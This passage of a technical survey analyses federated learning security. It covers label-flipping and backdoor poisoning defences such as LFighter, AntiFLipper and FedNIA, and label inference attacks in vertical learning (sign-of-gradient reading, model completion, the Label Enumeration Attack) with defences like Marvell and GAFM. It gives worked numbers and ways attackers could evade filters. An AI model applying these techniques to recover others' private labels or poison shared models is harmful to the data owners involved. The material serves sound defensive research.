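The attacks fit these mechanisms fairly well. Random flipping matches the first, and flipping from a source class to a target class the second. A backdoor matches the third, because whether a label is wrong depends on whether the input contains the trigger. This matching is a reconstruction, but it agrees with the formulas for the same attacks in *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025), a later paper by three of the four authors.

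Hallaji and colleagues tested the defence, along with several existing noisy-label classifiers, on two internet-of-things networks. According to the abstract, the results "indicate the effectiveness of the proposed approach", but it gives no figures from which to estimate how much accuracy the defence preserves or how many malicious clients it can withstand.

Its one strong claim is that the artificial noise and the noisy-label classifiers together eliminate the effect of corrupted updates. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, deliberate flips can be harder to handle than natural errors. The attack in *BadLabel* (2024) picks its flips so that wrong labels produce about the same loss as correct ones, and it sharply reduces the accuracy of existing noisy-label methods. A classifier that finds wrong labels by looking for unusually high losses would miss these flips. The second reason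 concerns averaging.

### Ten clients and one weight

Suppose ten clients each send a change to one weight of the model. Seven honest clients send $+1$ and three malicious ones send $-1$. The server's average is

$$\frac{7\times 1+3\times(-1)}{10}=0.4,$$

compared with 1 if nobody had attacked. Noise training can change only what the honest clients send. If they send $h$ instead of 1, the average becomes $0.7h-0.3$.

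If noise training leaves the honest updates unchanged, the average stays at 0.4. To bring it back to 1, each honest client would have to send about 1.86, which would overshoot badly in a round without attackers. Noise training could also lower the average, because a client trained to rely less on labels may respond less strongly to its own correct ones. If $h$ fell to 0.8, the average would drop to 0.26, and if $h$ fell below about 0.43, the attackers would control the direction of the change.

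More training rounds don't help. Suppose the seven honest clients always train the weight to $+1$ and the three attackers always train it to $-1$. Once the shared weight is at 0.4, each honest client sends an update of $+0.6$ and each attacker sends $-1.4$. The updates sum to $7\times0.6-3\times1.4=0$, so the weight stays at 0.4.

The defence could still be useful. A classifier only has to put an input on the correct side of its boundary, and 0.4 is still positive. If noise training gives the honest clients' models wider margins, the average may classify more inputs correctly even though the attackers have shifted it. Honest clients also make labelling mistakes, which noisy-label classifiers address directly. A client could also detect intrusions with the copy it has just trained on its own data. The attackers would then affect that copy only through the model the client started from.

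Whether noise-resistant training helps on a malicious client depends on how much of the client the attacker controls. An attacker who can change a device's labels but not its software would leave the training running. If the training cancelled the flips, so that the three poisoned clients sent 0 instead of $-1$, the average would rise to 0.7. This could work when the attacker flips a minority of the labels. If every hostile connection in a client's data is labelled "normal", the client has no correctly labelled hostile connections to learn from, and the shared model it received is the only remaining evidence that the labels are wrong.

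In every other case, the server has to decide whose updates to count, because no one else can. Excluding the three attackers gives an average of 1. The median of all ten numbers is also 1, and the server can compute it without knowing who the attackers are.

The median works here because the honest clients agree. Suppose the weight matters for only one class, and three of the honest clients have no examples of it. They send 0, the other four send $+1$, and the attackers send $-1$. The median is then 0, so the shared model learns nothing about that class. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, found a similar weakness in experiments. They tested existing robust aggregation rules, which replace the plain average, on handwritten digits with 20 clients, five of which relabelled 5s as 8s. The rules worked when every client had the same mix of digits and failed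 when the mixes differed. Their solution requires a clean, labelled dataset on the server, which many servers lack.

### LFighter

Jebreel and colleagues' method, later known as LFighter, uses a small part of each update to look for attackers. For a classifier with standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output for class $i$ is $p_i-y_i$, where $p_i$ is the model's predicted probability for that class and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others.

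If the shared model assigns a picture of a 5 a probability of 0.7 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being an 8, an honest client gets a gradient of $0.7-1=-0.3$ at the output for 5 and $+0.2$ at the output for 8. An attacker who has relabelled the picture as an 8 gets $+0.7$ and $0.2-1=-0.8$. The two gradients are identical at the other eight outputs, so the entire difference is in the parameters connected to the outputs for 5 and 8. Comparing whole updates would hide it among thousands or millions of irrelevant numbers. The difference also lasts, because honest clients and attackers keep pushing those two outputs in opposite directions while the errors for other classes shrink.

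In each round, the server identifies the two classes probably involved, extracts the corresponding gradients from every update, and clusters them. It then removes the updates in the suspicious cluster and averages the rest. Jebreel and colleagues tested this on three datasets with up to 50% attackers and reported that it worked however the data was distributed. Other researchers later reported less favourable results on unevenly distributed data.

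### AntiFLipper

Those tests come from *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a check that needs much less computation. Each client measures the current shared model's accuracy on its own labelled data and sends that number to the server with its update. If honest clients dominate the training, the shared model should do well on honest labels and badly on flipped ones.

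The server gives each of the $N$ clients a starting trust of $1/N$. In each round it compares client $j$'s accuracy $a_j$ with the average $\bar a$ and changes the client's trust by

$$\pm\,0.1\,(\bar a-a_j)^2,$$

with a minus sign for clients below the average. It then rescales the trust scores to add up to 1 and uses them as weights when it averages the updates. A client whose trust falls below 0.0005 in six rounds is out for good.

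Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious, and the model scores 90% on honest labels and 10% on flipped ones. The average score is 58%, so each attacker is 48 points below it and loses 0.023 in trust, more than the 0.01 it started with. If the attackers flip only a tenth of their labels, the model scores about 82% on their data. The gap is then a tenth as wide, and the penalty is a hundred times smaller because it depends on the square of the gap. Careful attackers can therefore stay in the model average for much longer, although each does less damage.

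Rahman and colleagues used 100 clients for the full set of MNIST digits and 20 for CIFAR-10. In both cases, 40% of the clients were malicious and swapped all their labels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on). For the uneven splits, each client's mix of classes came from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=1$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means more uneven data. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test data, averaged over all training rounds.

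| Data | Plain average | Median | LFighter | AntiFLipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 51.9 | 96.1 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| MNIST, uneven | 54.0 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10, even | 47.2 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 51.0 | 60.9 | 64.6 | 68.2 |

LFighter loses over five points on CIFAR-10 when the data is uneven, and AntiFLipper loses about two. On MNIST they perform similarly, and even the median does well. AntiFLipper found every attacker without excluding any honest clients, within 11 rounds on MNIST and 18 on CIFAR-10. With AntiFLipper, the server took about 3 milliseconds per round to combine the MNIST updates, compared with about 120 with LFighter. These times exclude the clients' own accuracy checks, which Rahman and colleagues estimate add 11% to the computation needed for local training.

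The same tests show that a defense can fail badly when it relies on a guess about how attackers behave. FoolsGold, an older method, assumes that attackers act together, so it reduces the influence of clients whose updates are similar. On evenly split MNIST, its accuracy was 0.36%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the shared model must have learned the attackers' swapped labels. FoolsGold presumably mistook the honest clients for attackers because they all had similar data.

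AntiFLipper's main weakness is that it relies on malicious clients to report their own poor accuracy. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a client could avoid the penalty by reporting a false accuracy close to the average. They assume that protected software or hardware prevents this and that attackers can change only their labels. But under that assumption, malicious clients would also run noise-resistant training, so the method of Hallaji and colleagues would face a much easier problem than in the averaging example. A fair comparison would test both methods under the same assumption, but the AntiFLipper experiments don't include noise training.

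An honest client with unusual data can also look like an attacker, because the shared model does badly on its labels. The counter of six low-trust rounds protects clients that have an occasional bad round, but not those whose data is always unusual. Rahman and colleagues did not test splits more uneven than $\alpha=1$.

### A generative network on the server

Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, try to avoid relying on the clients' reports or a clean dataset. They cite theoretical results showing that any aggregation rule that treats clients alike has a minimum error, which grows with the share of attackers and the differences between honest updates. Their server therefore tests each update on artificial data before averaging.

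The server makes this data with a generator, a network that turns random numbers $z$ and a chosen label $y$ into an input $G(z\mid y)$. It trains the generator to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[L\big(f_w(G(z\mid y)),\,y\big)\big],$$

where $f_w$ is the current shared model, which stays fixed. The generator thus learns to produce inputs that the shared model assigns to the chosen class. They needn't look like anything to a person. The server then runs every client's model on a set of these inputs and, in the version that Zafar and colleagues favour, rejects every client that scores no better than the average.

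This procedure trains a generator to agree with a second, frozen network, without simulating an attacker. An ordinary generative adversarial network instead trains its two networks against each other.

Zafar and colleagues simulated 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients shifted every label by one class (0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on) and multiplied their updates by four, which goes beyond label flipping. In the averaging example, the three attackers would each send $-4$, making the average $-0.5$ instead of $0.4$.

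The table gives test accuracy in per cent when 30% of clients are malicious. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. "Similar" means $\alpha=100$, where all clients have nearly the same mix of classes, and "very uneven" means $\alpha=0.1$. The geometric median is a robust aggregation rule that picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Data | Plain average | Geometric median | Generative filter | Filter, no attack |
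|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar | 11 | 11 | 99 | 99 |
| Fashion-MNIST, similar | 10 | 10 | 89 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 60 | 86 | 87 | 88 |
| MNIST, very uneven | 10 | 98 | 11 | 98 |
| Fashion-MNIST, very uneven | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 33 | 42 | 62 | 71 |

When clients have similar data, the filter removes almost all of the damage. Part of its advantage comes from the random selection of clients. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, a random group of ten has a malicious majority about 4% of the time, or in roughly eight of the 200 rounds. A median follows the majority, so a few such rounds may ruin the model, especially when the attackers enlarge their updates. The filter compares each client with how the previous shared model represents the classes, so it can reject the attackers even when they make up six of the ten selected clients.

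With very uneven data, the results contradict the paper's summary that the filter preserves high accuracy. On MNIST, the filter's accuracy falls to chance level, while the geometric median reaches 98%. On Fashion-MNIST, it is at chance level even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, it reaches 62%, only two points above the best competing rule. The filter probably fails because an honest client with examples of only two or three classes returns a model that does poorly on artificial inputs from all ten, so the server rejects it. It is hard to explain why the geometric median succeeds on uneven MNIST but collapses on similar data, which suggests that results can vary a good deal from run to run.

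Zafar and colleagues leave backdoors and adaptive attacks to future work. Training the generator requires only the shared model, which every client selected for a round receives. A malicious client could therefore adapt by training its own generator and adjusting its update until it passed.

### From the clients to the server

*FedNIA*, a later paper from the team that proposed the noise-training defence, presents a server-side defence. It describes client and server defences as compatible because they protect different ends of the system. It also criticises adversarial training for assuming knowledge of the attack distribution, and the same criticism applies to artificial label noise.

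In FedNIA, the server feeds random noise into each client's model and records how strongly every neuron responds. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns the shared model's typical responses. The server excludes a client as suspect if the autoencoder's error in reconstructing its responses is more than two standard deviations above the average. The tests used 50 clients with unevenly distributed data ($\alpha=0.5$), and 2 to 20% of the clients were malicious. The paper reports that accuracy remained relatively stable throughout that range.

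However, the server can never exclude more than a fifth of the clients in one round. By Cantelli's inequality, which the paper uses to justify the threshold, at most a fifth of any set of numbers can be two or more standard deviations above its average. The tests stop at exactly that share. A lower threshold would raise the limit but would also exclude more honest clients. In the example with three attackers out of ten, if the attackers all had the same high error and the honest clients all had the same low error, the attackers would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the server would keep them all.

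## How a party without labels recovers them

In vertical learning, a passive party can recover labels while following the protocol exactly, so the server-side filters that horizontal learning uses to detect bad client updates don't catch it. At USENIX Security 2022, Fu and colleagues presented the attacks that later defences are usually built to stop. Their direct attack reads labels from gradients, and their passive attack gets them from the trained bottom model. Their active attack also uses the bottom model, but first interferes with training so that the model leaks more label information.

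### Reading a label from the sign of a gradient

The direct attack works on systems without a top model. In these systems, each bottom model outputs one score per class, and the active party adds up the scores and converts the totals into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for class $i$ is $p_i-y_i$, the same quantity that LFighter examines in horizontal learning. Because the scores are only added together, every passive party receives this gradient unchanged.

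Suppose the joint model gives a patient probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for three classes, and the true class is the third. The gradient is

$$(0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)-(0,\ 0,\ 1)=(0.2,\ 0.5,\ -0.7).$$

The negative entry gives the label, even though the model predicts class 2. This always works because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which makes the entry for the true class negative and all others positive. The attacker needs no auxiliary labels and can start in the first round of training.

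Fu and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 1.00 on all six of their datasets, as the mathematics implies. The attack recovers labels only for training samples, since the active party sends no gradients once the model is in use. But the attacker can then use the recovered labels as auxiliary labels in the passive attack to infer the labels of other samples.

If there is a top model, the gradient passes back through it before reaching the passive party. This mixes the entries, so their signs no longer identify the class, but the gradient can still contain some information about the label. Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, observed that gradients for samples with the same label tend to be similar. They sorted the gradients into as many groups as there are classes, used one labelled sample per class to name the groups, and reported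 an accuracy close to 100%. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* (2021) recovered labels even when the gradients were encrypted and averaged over a batch.

### Completing the bottom model

The passive attack, model completion, starts after training. The attacker adds a few layers with random weights to its bottom model to form a complete classifier, then fine-tunes the classifier on its auxiliary labels. A few dozen labels can be enough because the gradients received during training have already adjusted the bottom model to separate the classes, and the attacker only has to learn which class is which.

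The attacker also uses its tens of thousands of unlabelled samples. It uses the classifier to predict a label for each one, sharpens the prediction slightly (60% against 40% becomes about 62% against 38%) and trains on the result as if it were a real label. It also blends pairs of samples and their labels to create more training examples. Fu and colleagues adapted this procedure from the MixMatch method and used a similar one for text.

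The main experiments had two parties. Each photograph was cut in half, and the attacker received one side. CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 are photograph collections like CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and CINIC-10 is several times larger. BHI contains breast tissue images labelled by whether they show a common form of cancer, and each party received different images from the same patient. Yahoo Answers contains questions sorted by topic, and Criteo records whether people clicked on advertisements.

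The table gives attack accuracy in per cent, except for BHI. For CIFAR-100, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the attacker's top five guesses. The last column gives the joint model's result on test data without an attack.

| Data | Auxiliary labels | Passive, training set | Passive, test set | Active, training set | Active, test set | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
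| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 80.2 | 63.0 | 84.8 | 63.4 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 62.7 | 43.2 | 67.3 | 47.0 | 75.1 |
| CINIC-10 | 40 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 78.2 | 60.0 | 73.7 |
| Yahoo Answers | 100 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 71.7 |
| Criteo | 100 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| BHI (F1 score) | 70 | 0.7614 | 0.7519 | 0.7824 | 0.7673 | 0.8340 |

The F1 score combines the share of actual positives that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. It suits BHI because only about 28% of the images are positive. Answering "positive" every time would score about 0.44, so a score of 0.7614 from 70 labels indicates a serious leak.

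On the photographs, the attack does much better on the training set than on the test set. The bottom model has probably memorised some training labels through the gradients, as well as learning features that help with any image. There is almost no such gap on Yahoo Answers and Criteo.

To measure how much the joint training contributes, Fu and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a bottom model that had random weights, keeping everything else the same. The figures are training-set accuracies in per cent.

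| Auxiliary labels | Bottom model from joint training | Random bottom model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.5 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 70.8 | 11.9 |
| 40 | 80.2 | 17.0 |
| 120 | 84.1 | 18.7 |
| 320 | 85.4 | 32.9 |

With one label per class, the attacker who took part in the training recovers about two thirds of the labels, while the one who didn't does barely better than chance. The second attacker is the right kind of baseline, but its score is probably too low. Fu and colleagues left out MixMatch's image augmentation so that the method would also work on other kinds of data, which weakens it on photographs. *LEA* cites a clustering method that reaches 79% on whole CIFAR-10 images without using any labels. A skilled attacker could therefore learn a good deal from its half of each image without joining the training, so joint training accounts for less of the label recovery than the table suggests.

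The attack's success also depends on how many features the attacker holds. On Criteo, a passive party with an eighth of the features could infer hardly anything, while one with more than 35% scored above 65%. The task matters too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* when they gave the same data new labels that fitted its natural groupings less well. Unlike Liu and Lyu, they also got very low accuracy from an attack that sorts gradients by class.

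Inferred labels can expose other private information. In a small test on tumour records, Fu and colleagues inferred the diagnosis with 86% accuracy. When they added the inferred diagnosis as a feature, their accuracy in inferring the tumour's radius rose from 64% to 72%.

### Making the joint model lean on the attacker

A top model relies most on the embeddings that most improve its predictions. In the active attack, the passive party changes how it trains its bottom model so that this model learns faster than the other parties' models. The top model then relies more on this bottom model, which therefore learns more about the labels from the gradients it receives. After training, the passive party uses model completion as before.

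The active attack's gain over the passive one ranges from half a point on Criteo's training set to about six points on CINIC-10's. On CIFAR-10 it adds 4.6 points on the training set but only 0.4 on the test set, so there it mostly recovers more of the memorised labels. The active attack can help more when the attacker has few features. With an eighth of Criteo's features, the passive attack nearly failed, while the active attack reached about 60%.

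The active party is unlikely to notice, because the joint model works about as well as before. Its accuracy fell by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than half a point on Criteo, and its F1 score on BHI rose. Fu and colleagues also tried letting the honest party speed up its own bottom model in the same way. This hardly affected the joint model, but it was a poor defence. It lowered the attacker's score by at most 6.6 points and raised it slightly on Yahoo Answers.

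Adding parties reduces the attacker's influence. On BHI, the active attack's F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight parties and fell to 0.64 with ten. It rose back to 0.76 when the attacker added two features that overlapped with those of other parties, an overlap that could easily exist between a bank and a finance company.

The active party has more control over where to cut the network. With a 23-layer network on CIFAR-10, an attacker whose bottom model had a single layer recovered only about 18% of the labels. On Criteo, a simpler task, an attacker with one layer still recovered about 63%. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend a complex top model and limited bottom models, though this clearly won't be enough for every task.

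### Four defences that alter the gradients

During training, the gradients are the only thing the active party sends to the attacker, so Fu and colleagues tested four ways of altering them:

- **Noisy gradients.** The active party adds random noise to every value.
- **Gradient compression.** It sends only the largest values and replaces the rest with zero.
- **Privacy-preserving deep learning.** It picks values at random, adds noise, and keeps those that exceed a threshold until it has a set share of them. The rest become zero. Shokri and Shmatikov designed this method for horizontal learning in 2015.
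- **Discrete SGD.** It discards extreme values and rounds the others to a fixed number of levels. Fu and colleagues designed this as a milder form of signSGD, which sends only signs and usually prevented the vertical model from learning its task.

The table shows how well the direct attack worked on CIFAR-10 against a mild and a strong setting of each defence. Both result columns are accuracies in per cent.

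| Defence | Setting | Joint model | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradients | Scale 0.001 | 83.2 | 49.1 |
| Noisy gradients | Scale 0.01 | 71.9 | 24.5 |
| Gradient compression | 25% of values sent | 80.5 | 92.5 |
| Gradient compression | 10% of values sent | 10.0 | 0.6 |
| Privacy-preserving deep learning | 50% of values sent | 82.2 | 38.9 |
| Privacy-preserving deep learning | 25% of values sent | 19.9 | 9.7 |
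| Discrete SGD | 24 levels | 81.5 | 97.6 |
| Discrete SGD | 6 levels | 65.8 | 90.9 |

Noise works as a defense because it flips signs. Rounding rarely does, so discrete SGD barely hinders the attack. Compression fails because it tends to keep the entry that reveals the label, which is the largest in magnitude. The entries of $p-y$ sum to zero and only the label's entry is negative, so its magnitude equals the sum of the others. In the three-class example, the negative entry is $-0.7$ and the two positive entries add up to $0.7$.

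Privacy-preserving deep learning gives the best result, but an attacker who recovers 39% of 50,000 labels has still learned a lot. Fu and colleagues point out that the attacker can also use the inferred labels as a starting point for model completion, although many would be wrong.

None of the four defences stopped the active attack while keeping the joint model's performance acceptable. On CIFAR-10, privacy-preserving deep learning reduced the attacker's accuracy to about 25%, but it also lowered the joint model's accuracy from 81% to around 40%. Discrete SGD reduced the attacker's accuracy to the same level and lowered the joint model's to around 60%, so it is the least bad option against this attack, though it is useless against the direct one. On BHI, strong compression lowered the F1 scores of both the attacker and the joint model by about 0.30, while on Criteo compression had no visible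 effect on either.

Altering the gradients also makes the bottom model learn less, and both the attack and the joint task depend on how well that model learns. On CIFAR-10, moderate gradient noise even made the attack stronger. Fu and colleagues suggest that the noise may have acted like adversarial training on inputs, helping the model learn a more robust representation of the attacker's data.

### Guessing the labels of whole groups

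The Label Enumeration Attack, which *LEA* presented in March 2026, requires no auxiliary labels. It assumes that the attacker's samples fall into natural groups that match the classes, and that the attacker knows how many classes there are. It has four steps:

1. The attacker sorts its samples into $n$ groups, one for each class, without knowing which group has which label.
2. It lists every possible way of assigning the $n$ labels to the $n$ groups. For each assignment, it makes a copy of its bottom model, adding a substitute top layer if the system has a top model.
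3. It trains each copy for one round on the assigned labels and compares the resulting gradient with the gradient from the first round of real training.
4. It keeps the copy with the most similar gradient and trains it fully to predict labels.

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. On a two-class dataset of breast cancer records, with a neural network and a top model, the correct assignment scored 0.87 and the wrong one $-0.70$. Comparing fully trained models is less reliable, since for logistic regression, a simpler model, the wrong assignment produced the more similar parameters.

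With $n$ classes there are $n!$ assignments, which means 2 for two classes, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. A cheaper version, Binary-LEA, takes two groups at a time and tries only the possible labels for that pair. For ten classes, it needs

$$10\times9+8\times7+6\times5+4\times3+2\times1=190$$

copies, and the number grows roughly with the cube of $n$. All ten digits of MNIST took 82 minutes, while the full enumeration would have taken about three years. By the same formula, a task with 100 classes would require 169,150 copies, each trained for one round.

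The results below are percentages. The credit data is about loan applicants. The ranges cover different models and, for the breast cancer records, different ways of dividing the features.

| Data | Copies | Samples grouped correctly | Attack, no top model | Attack, top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 2 | 92–93 | 92–97 | 92–96 |
| Credit data | 2 | 94 | 84–94 | 81–94 |
| MNIST, three digits | 6 | 93 | 96 | 98 |
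| MNIST, five digits | 26 | 91 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 190 | 89 | 94 | 83 |

The credit results are weak evidence because one label is about ten times as common as the other, so always guessing the common label would be right about 91% of the time. The digit results are better evidence, though the attacker held almost two thirds of each image and digits are easy to group. When the attacker had only one feature of the credit data, neither its groups nor its attack did better than chance.

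*LEA* also reports accuracy 50 to 90% higher than the best earlier attacks, but this comparison is with model completion given no auxiliary labels, which leaves it guessing at random. With even one label per class, model completion performs much better, as the CIFAR-10 figures show. Attacking without labels is also not entirely new. Liu and Lyu could already match their groups to classes by size when the classes were very uneven, and *Toward more practical label inference attacks* (2026) adapts a classifier from another domain to attack systems that learn from graphs.

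If there is a top model, the method also requires all of its weights to start out positive. The attacker makes its substitute layer positive too, so that the gradients are comparable. Common initialisation methods use weights of both signs. Since the active party chooses the top model's starting weights, it may be able to weaken this attack without losing accuracy.

The attack remained accurate even when gradient noise was strong enough to reduce the joint model's accuracy substantially. The attacker only has to identify the best match among its candidates, and noise that lowers every similarity score can leave the candidates' ranking unchanged. Reversing the order of scores as far apart as 0.87 and $-0.70$ takes a great deal of noise. Compression made almost no difference on the breast cancer and credit data but lowered the attack's accuracy on MNIST.

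*LEA* proposes a different defence, in which the active party secretly swaps the labels before training and swaps the predictions back afterwards. The attacker can still group the examples by class but gets the wrong labels for the groups. In a two-class task, one auxiliary label is enough to undo the swap, and in skewed data the sizes of the groups reveal the true labels.

### What a simulated attacker would have to imitate

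A direct attack recovers the label by finding the negative entry in the gradient. Training against a simulated version of this attack does not help, because the entry for the true class is $p-1$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class, and this is negative whatever the model's parameters are. The active party has to alter the gradients or add a top model instead.

Model completion is more promising. The active party can train the simulated attacker on all its labels, many more than a real attacker would have. But a real attacker also fine-tunes the bottom model, and the active party can't simulate that step without the passive party's parameters and features. A bottom model whose embeddings reveal little to a fixed classifier might still reveal a lot after some fine-tuning.

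For the active attack, the simulation would also need a passive party that trains its bottom model by its own rules and adjusts those rules as the defence takes effect.

To defend against the Label Enumeration Attack, the active party could group the embeddings, since it doesn't have the features, and check whether the correct assignment of labels to groups stands out. But the attacker needs only the gradient from the first round, when adversarial training has not yet changed the model. The active party would have to disguise that gradient in some other way or prepare the model before the first exchange. With either measure, the attacker could still find the groups in its own data.

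## Hiding labels in the gradients: worst-case noise and a generative adversarial loss

In the gradient defences that Fu and colleagues tested, the active party treats every sample alike. But it knows the labels, so it could add noise shaped to hide the difference between the two classes' gradients. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced Marvell, which chooses such noise and is designed to protect against the best possible observer. GAFM, a later method, changes the loss so that the gradients themselves differ less by class. Both methods are designed for tasks with two classes.

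### Leak AUC

With two classes, the top model $h$ turns an embedding $z$ into a single score, which becomes the probability $p$ that the sample is positive. The passive party receives the gradient

$$g=(p-y)\,\nabla h(z),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a positive sample and 0 for a negative one. Its length and its direction can both reveal the label. In advertising, many people who are interested in a product still don't buy it, so the model is seldom confident about the actual buyers. Their error $|p-y|$ is therefore usually large, and so are their gradients. The direction is informative because the sign of $p-y$ gives away the class, as in the direct attack, so the two classes' gradients point in roughly opposite directions.

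Li and colleagues turned these observations into two attacks. The norm attack ranks samples by gradient length, and the cosine attack ranks them by how closely their gradients line up with the gradient of a known positive sample.

Leak AUC measures how well such an attack ranks positive samples above negative ones. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of positives found against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the attacker varies its threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive sample ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 means the ranking separates the classes perfectly and 0.5 means it is no better than chance. Unlike attack accuracy, it doesn't reward an attacker for always guessing the common class. Early in training on the Criteo advertising data, the norm attack had a leak AUC above 0.9 and the cosine attack reached 1.

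### Noise along one line: max_norm

Li and colleagues first propose a simple defence, max_norm, which makes all gradients in a batch equally long on average. If $g_{\max}$ is the longest gradient in the batch and $\xi$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, the active party replaces each gradient $g_j$ with

$$\tilde g_j=(1+\sigma_j\xi)\,g_j,\qquad \sigma_j=\sqrt{\frac{\|g_{\max}\|^2}{\|g_j\|^2}-1}.$$

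A gradient a third as long as the longest one gets $\sigma_j\approx2.83$, enough noise to reverse its direction 36% of the time. The longest gradient gets no noise. Their average squared lengths are then equal, but their lengths can still be distinguished, because the noisy gradient in this example is shorter than the longest one 68% of the time.

The max_norm defense has no parameters to tune, so the active party can't give up some accuracy for more privacy. Li and colleagues also warn that attacks they haven't considered might break the defense.

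### Marvell's worst-case observer

Marvell starts from a min-max problem. The active party adds random noise with distribution $D_1$ to the gradients of positive samples and $D_0$ to those of negative samples, and the attacker may use any scoring rule $r$ on the result:

$$\min_{D_1,D_0}\ \max_r\ \mathrm{AUC}(r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1)+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)\le P.$$

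Here $\pi$ is the share of positive samples, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1)$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)$ are the total variances of the noise for each class. Without the budget $P$, the solution would be infinite noise, which would hide the labels but make training impossible. The noise averages to zero, so it doesn't push the bottom model in any direction.

The inner maximum is hard to optimise directly, so Li and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it. Let $\epsilon$ be the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the noisy gradient distributions, a measure of how different they are that equals 0 when they are identical. If $\epsilon<4$, then

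$$\max_r \mathrm{AUC}(r)\ \le\ \frac12+\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}}2-\frac{\epsilon}{8}.$$

Marvell replaces the simulated attacker with a formula that bounds how well any attacker can do. To make the problem solvable, it treats each class's gradients as normally distributed, which reduces the search for the best noise to four numbers.

Suppose each embedding is a single number that the top model uses directly as its score. At the start of training, the model gives every sample a probability of about 0.5, so the gradients cluster around $-0.5$ for positive samples and $+0.5$ for negative ones. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the classes are equally common, almost any threshold near zero separates them perfectly.

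Marvell sets its budget to $P=s\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the class averages, here 1, and $s$ is the noise setting. With $s=4$, both classes get noise with a standard deviation of 2. The averages are still 1 apart, but the clusters now overlap so much that the best possible attacker has a leak AUC of 0.64. The formula guarantees at most 0.72, which is somewhat pessimistic. If the positive gradients had initially been more spread out, Marvell would have given them less noise to make both clusters equally wide.

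Marvell's main advantage over adding equal noise in every direction is that it concentrates noise along the line between the two class averages, which matters because real gradients have many dimensions. In the model for ISIC, a collection of skin images labelled for cancer, each gradient has 1,600 entries, so equal noise puts only 1/1,600 of its variance along that line. Even large amounts of equal noise left the cosine attack with a leak AUC above 0.9, while Marvell reduced it to about 0.6.

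On ISIC and Criteo, Marvell almost always gave a better trade-off between leak AUC and task performance than equal noise. The simpler max_norm surprisingly matched Marvell and sometimes leaked less at the same task performance. That comparison covers only the norm and cosine attacks, which max_norm was designed to stop.

Marvell's guarantee applies to one noisy gradient at a time, but the passive party receives a new gradient for the same sample on every pass through the data. If the underlying gradients stayed the same in the one-dimensional example, averaging 25 of them per sample would cut the noise's standard deviation from 2 to 0.4 and raise the leak AUC from 0.64 to about 0.96. In real training the gradients change, which makes the attack harder, but the sign of $p-y$ stays the same for a given sample. Li and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could exploit old gradients in this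 way.

### GAFM's two losses

Han and Guan (2023), in *GAN-based Vertical Federated Learning for Label Protection in Binary Classification*, take a different approach with GAFM, the Generative Adversarial Federated Model. The active party runs both a generator and a discriminator. The generator $G$ replaces the top model and turns the sum of the passive parties' embeddings, $f(X)$, into a prediction $\hat Y$. The discriminator $D$ receives individual numbers, some of them true labels and some of them predictions, and learns to tell the two apart. Their loss is

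$$L_{\mathrm{GAN}}=\mathbb{E}\big[D(Y+\varepsilon)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat Y)\big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise. The discriminator tries to raise this loss, and the generator and the bottom models try to lower it.

This game compares the predictions with the labels only as groups. A model that predicted the right number of positives but chose the wrong people could satisfy it. When Han and Guan trained with this loss alone, task AUC (the same measure, applied to the joint model's predictions) was only about 0.5 on IMDB and Criteo. They therefore add a second loss that links each sample to a softened version of its own label:

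$$\tilde Y=\begin{cases}0.5+u & \text{if } Y=1\\ 0.5-u & \text{if } Y=0\end{cases}\qquad u \text{ uniform between } 0 \text{ and } \Delta\le0.5,$$

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde Y\log q+(1-\tilde Y)\log(1-q)\big].$$

Here $q$ is the probability obtained directly from $f(X)$ and $\Delta$ is a setting, unrelated to the distance in Marvell. The full problem is

$$\min_{G,\,f}\ \max_D\ \big(\gamma L_{\mathrm{GAN}}+L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big),$$

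with $\gamma$ setting the balance. In each round the active party updates the discriminator, then the generator, and then sends the passive parties a gradient that combines both losses.

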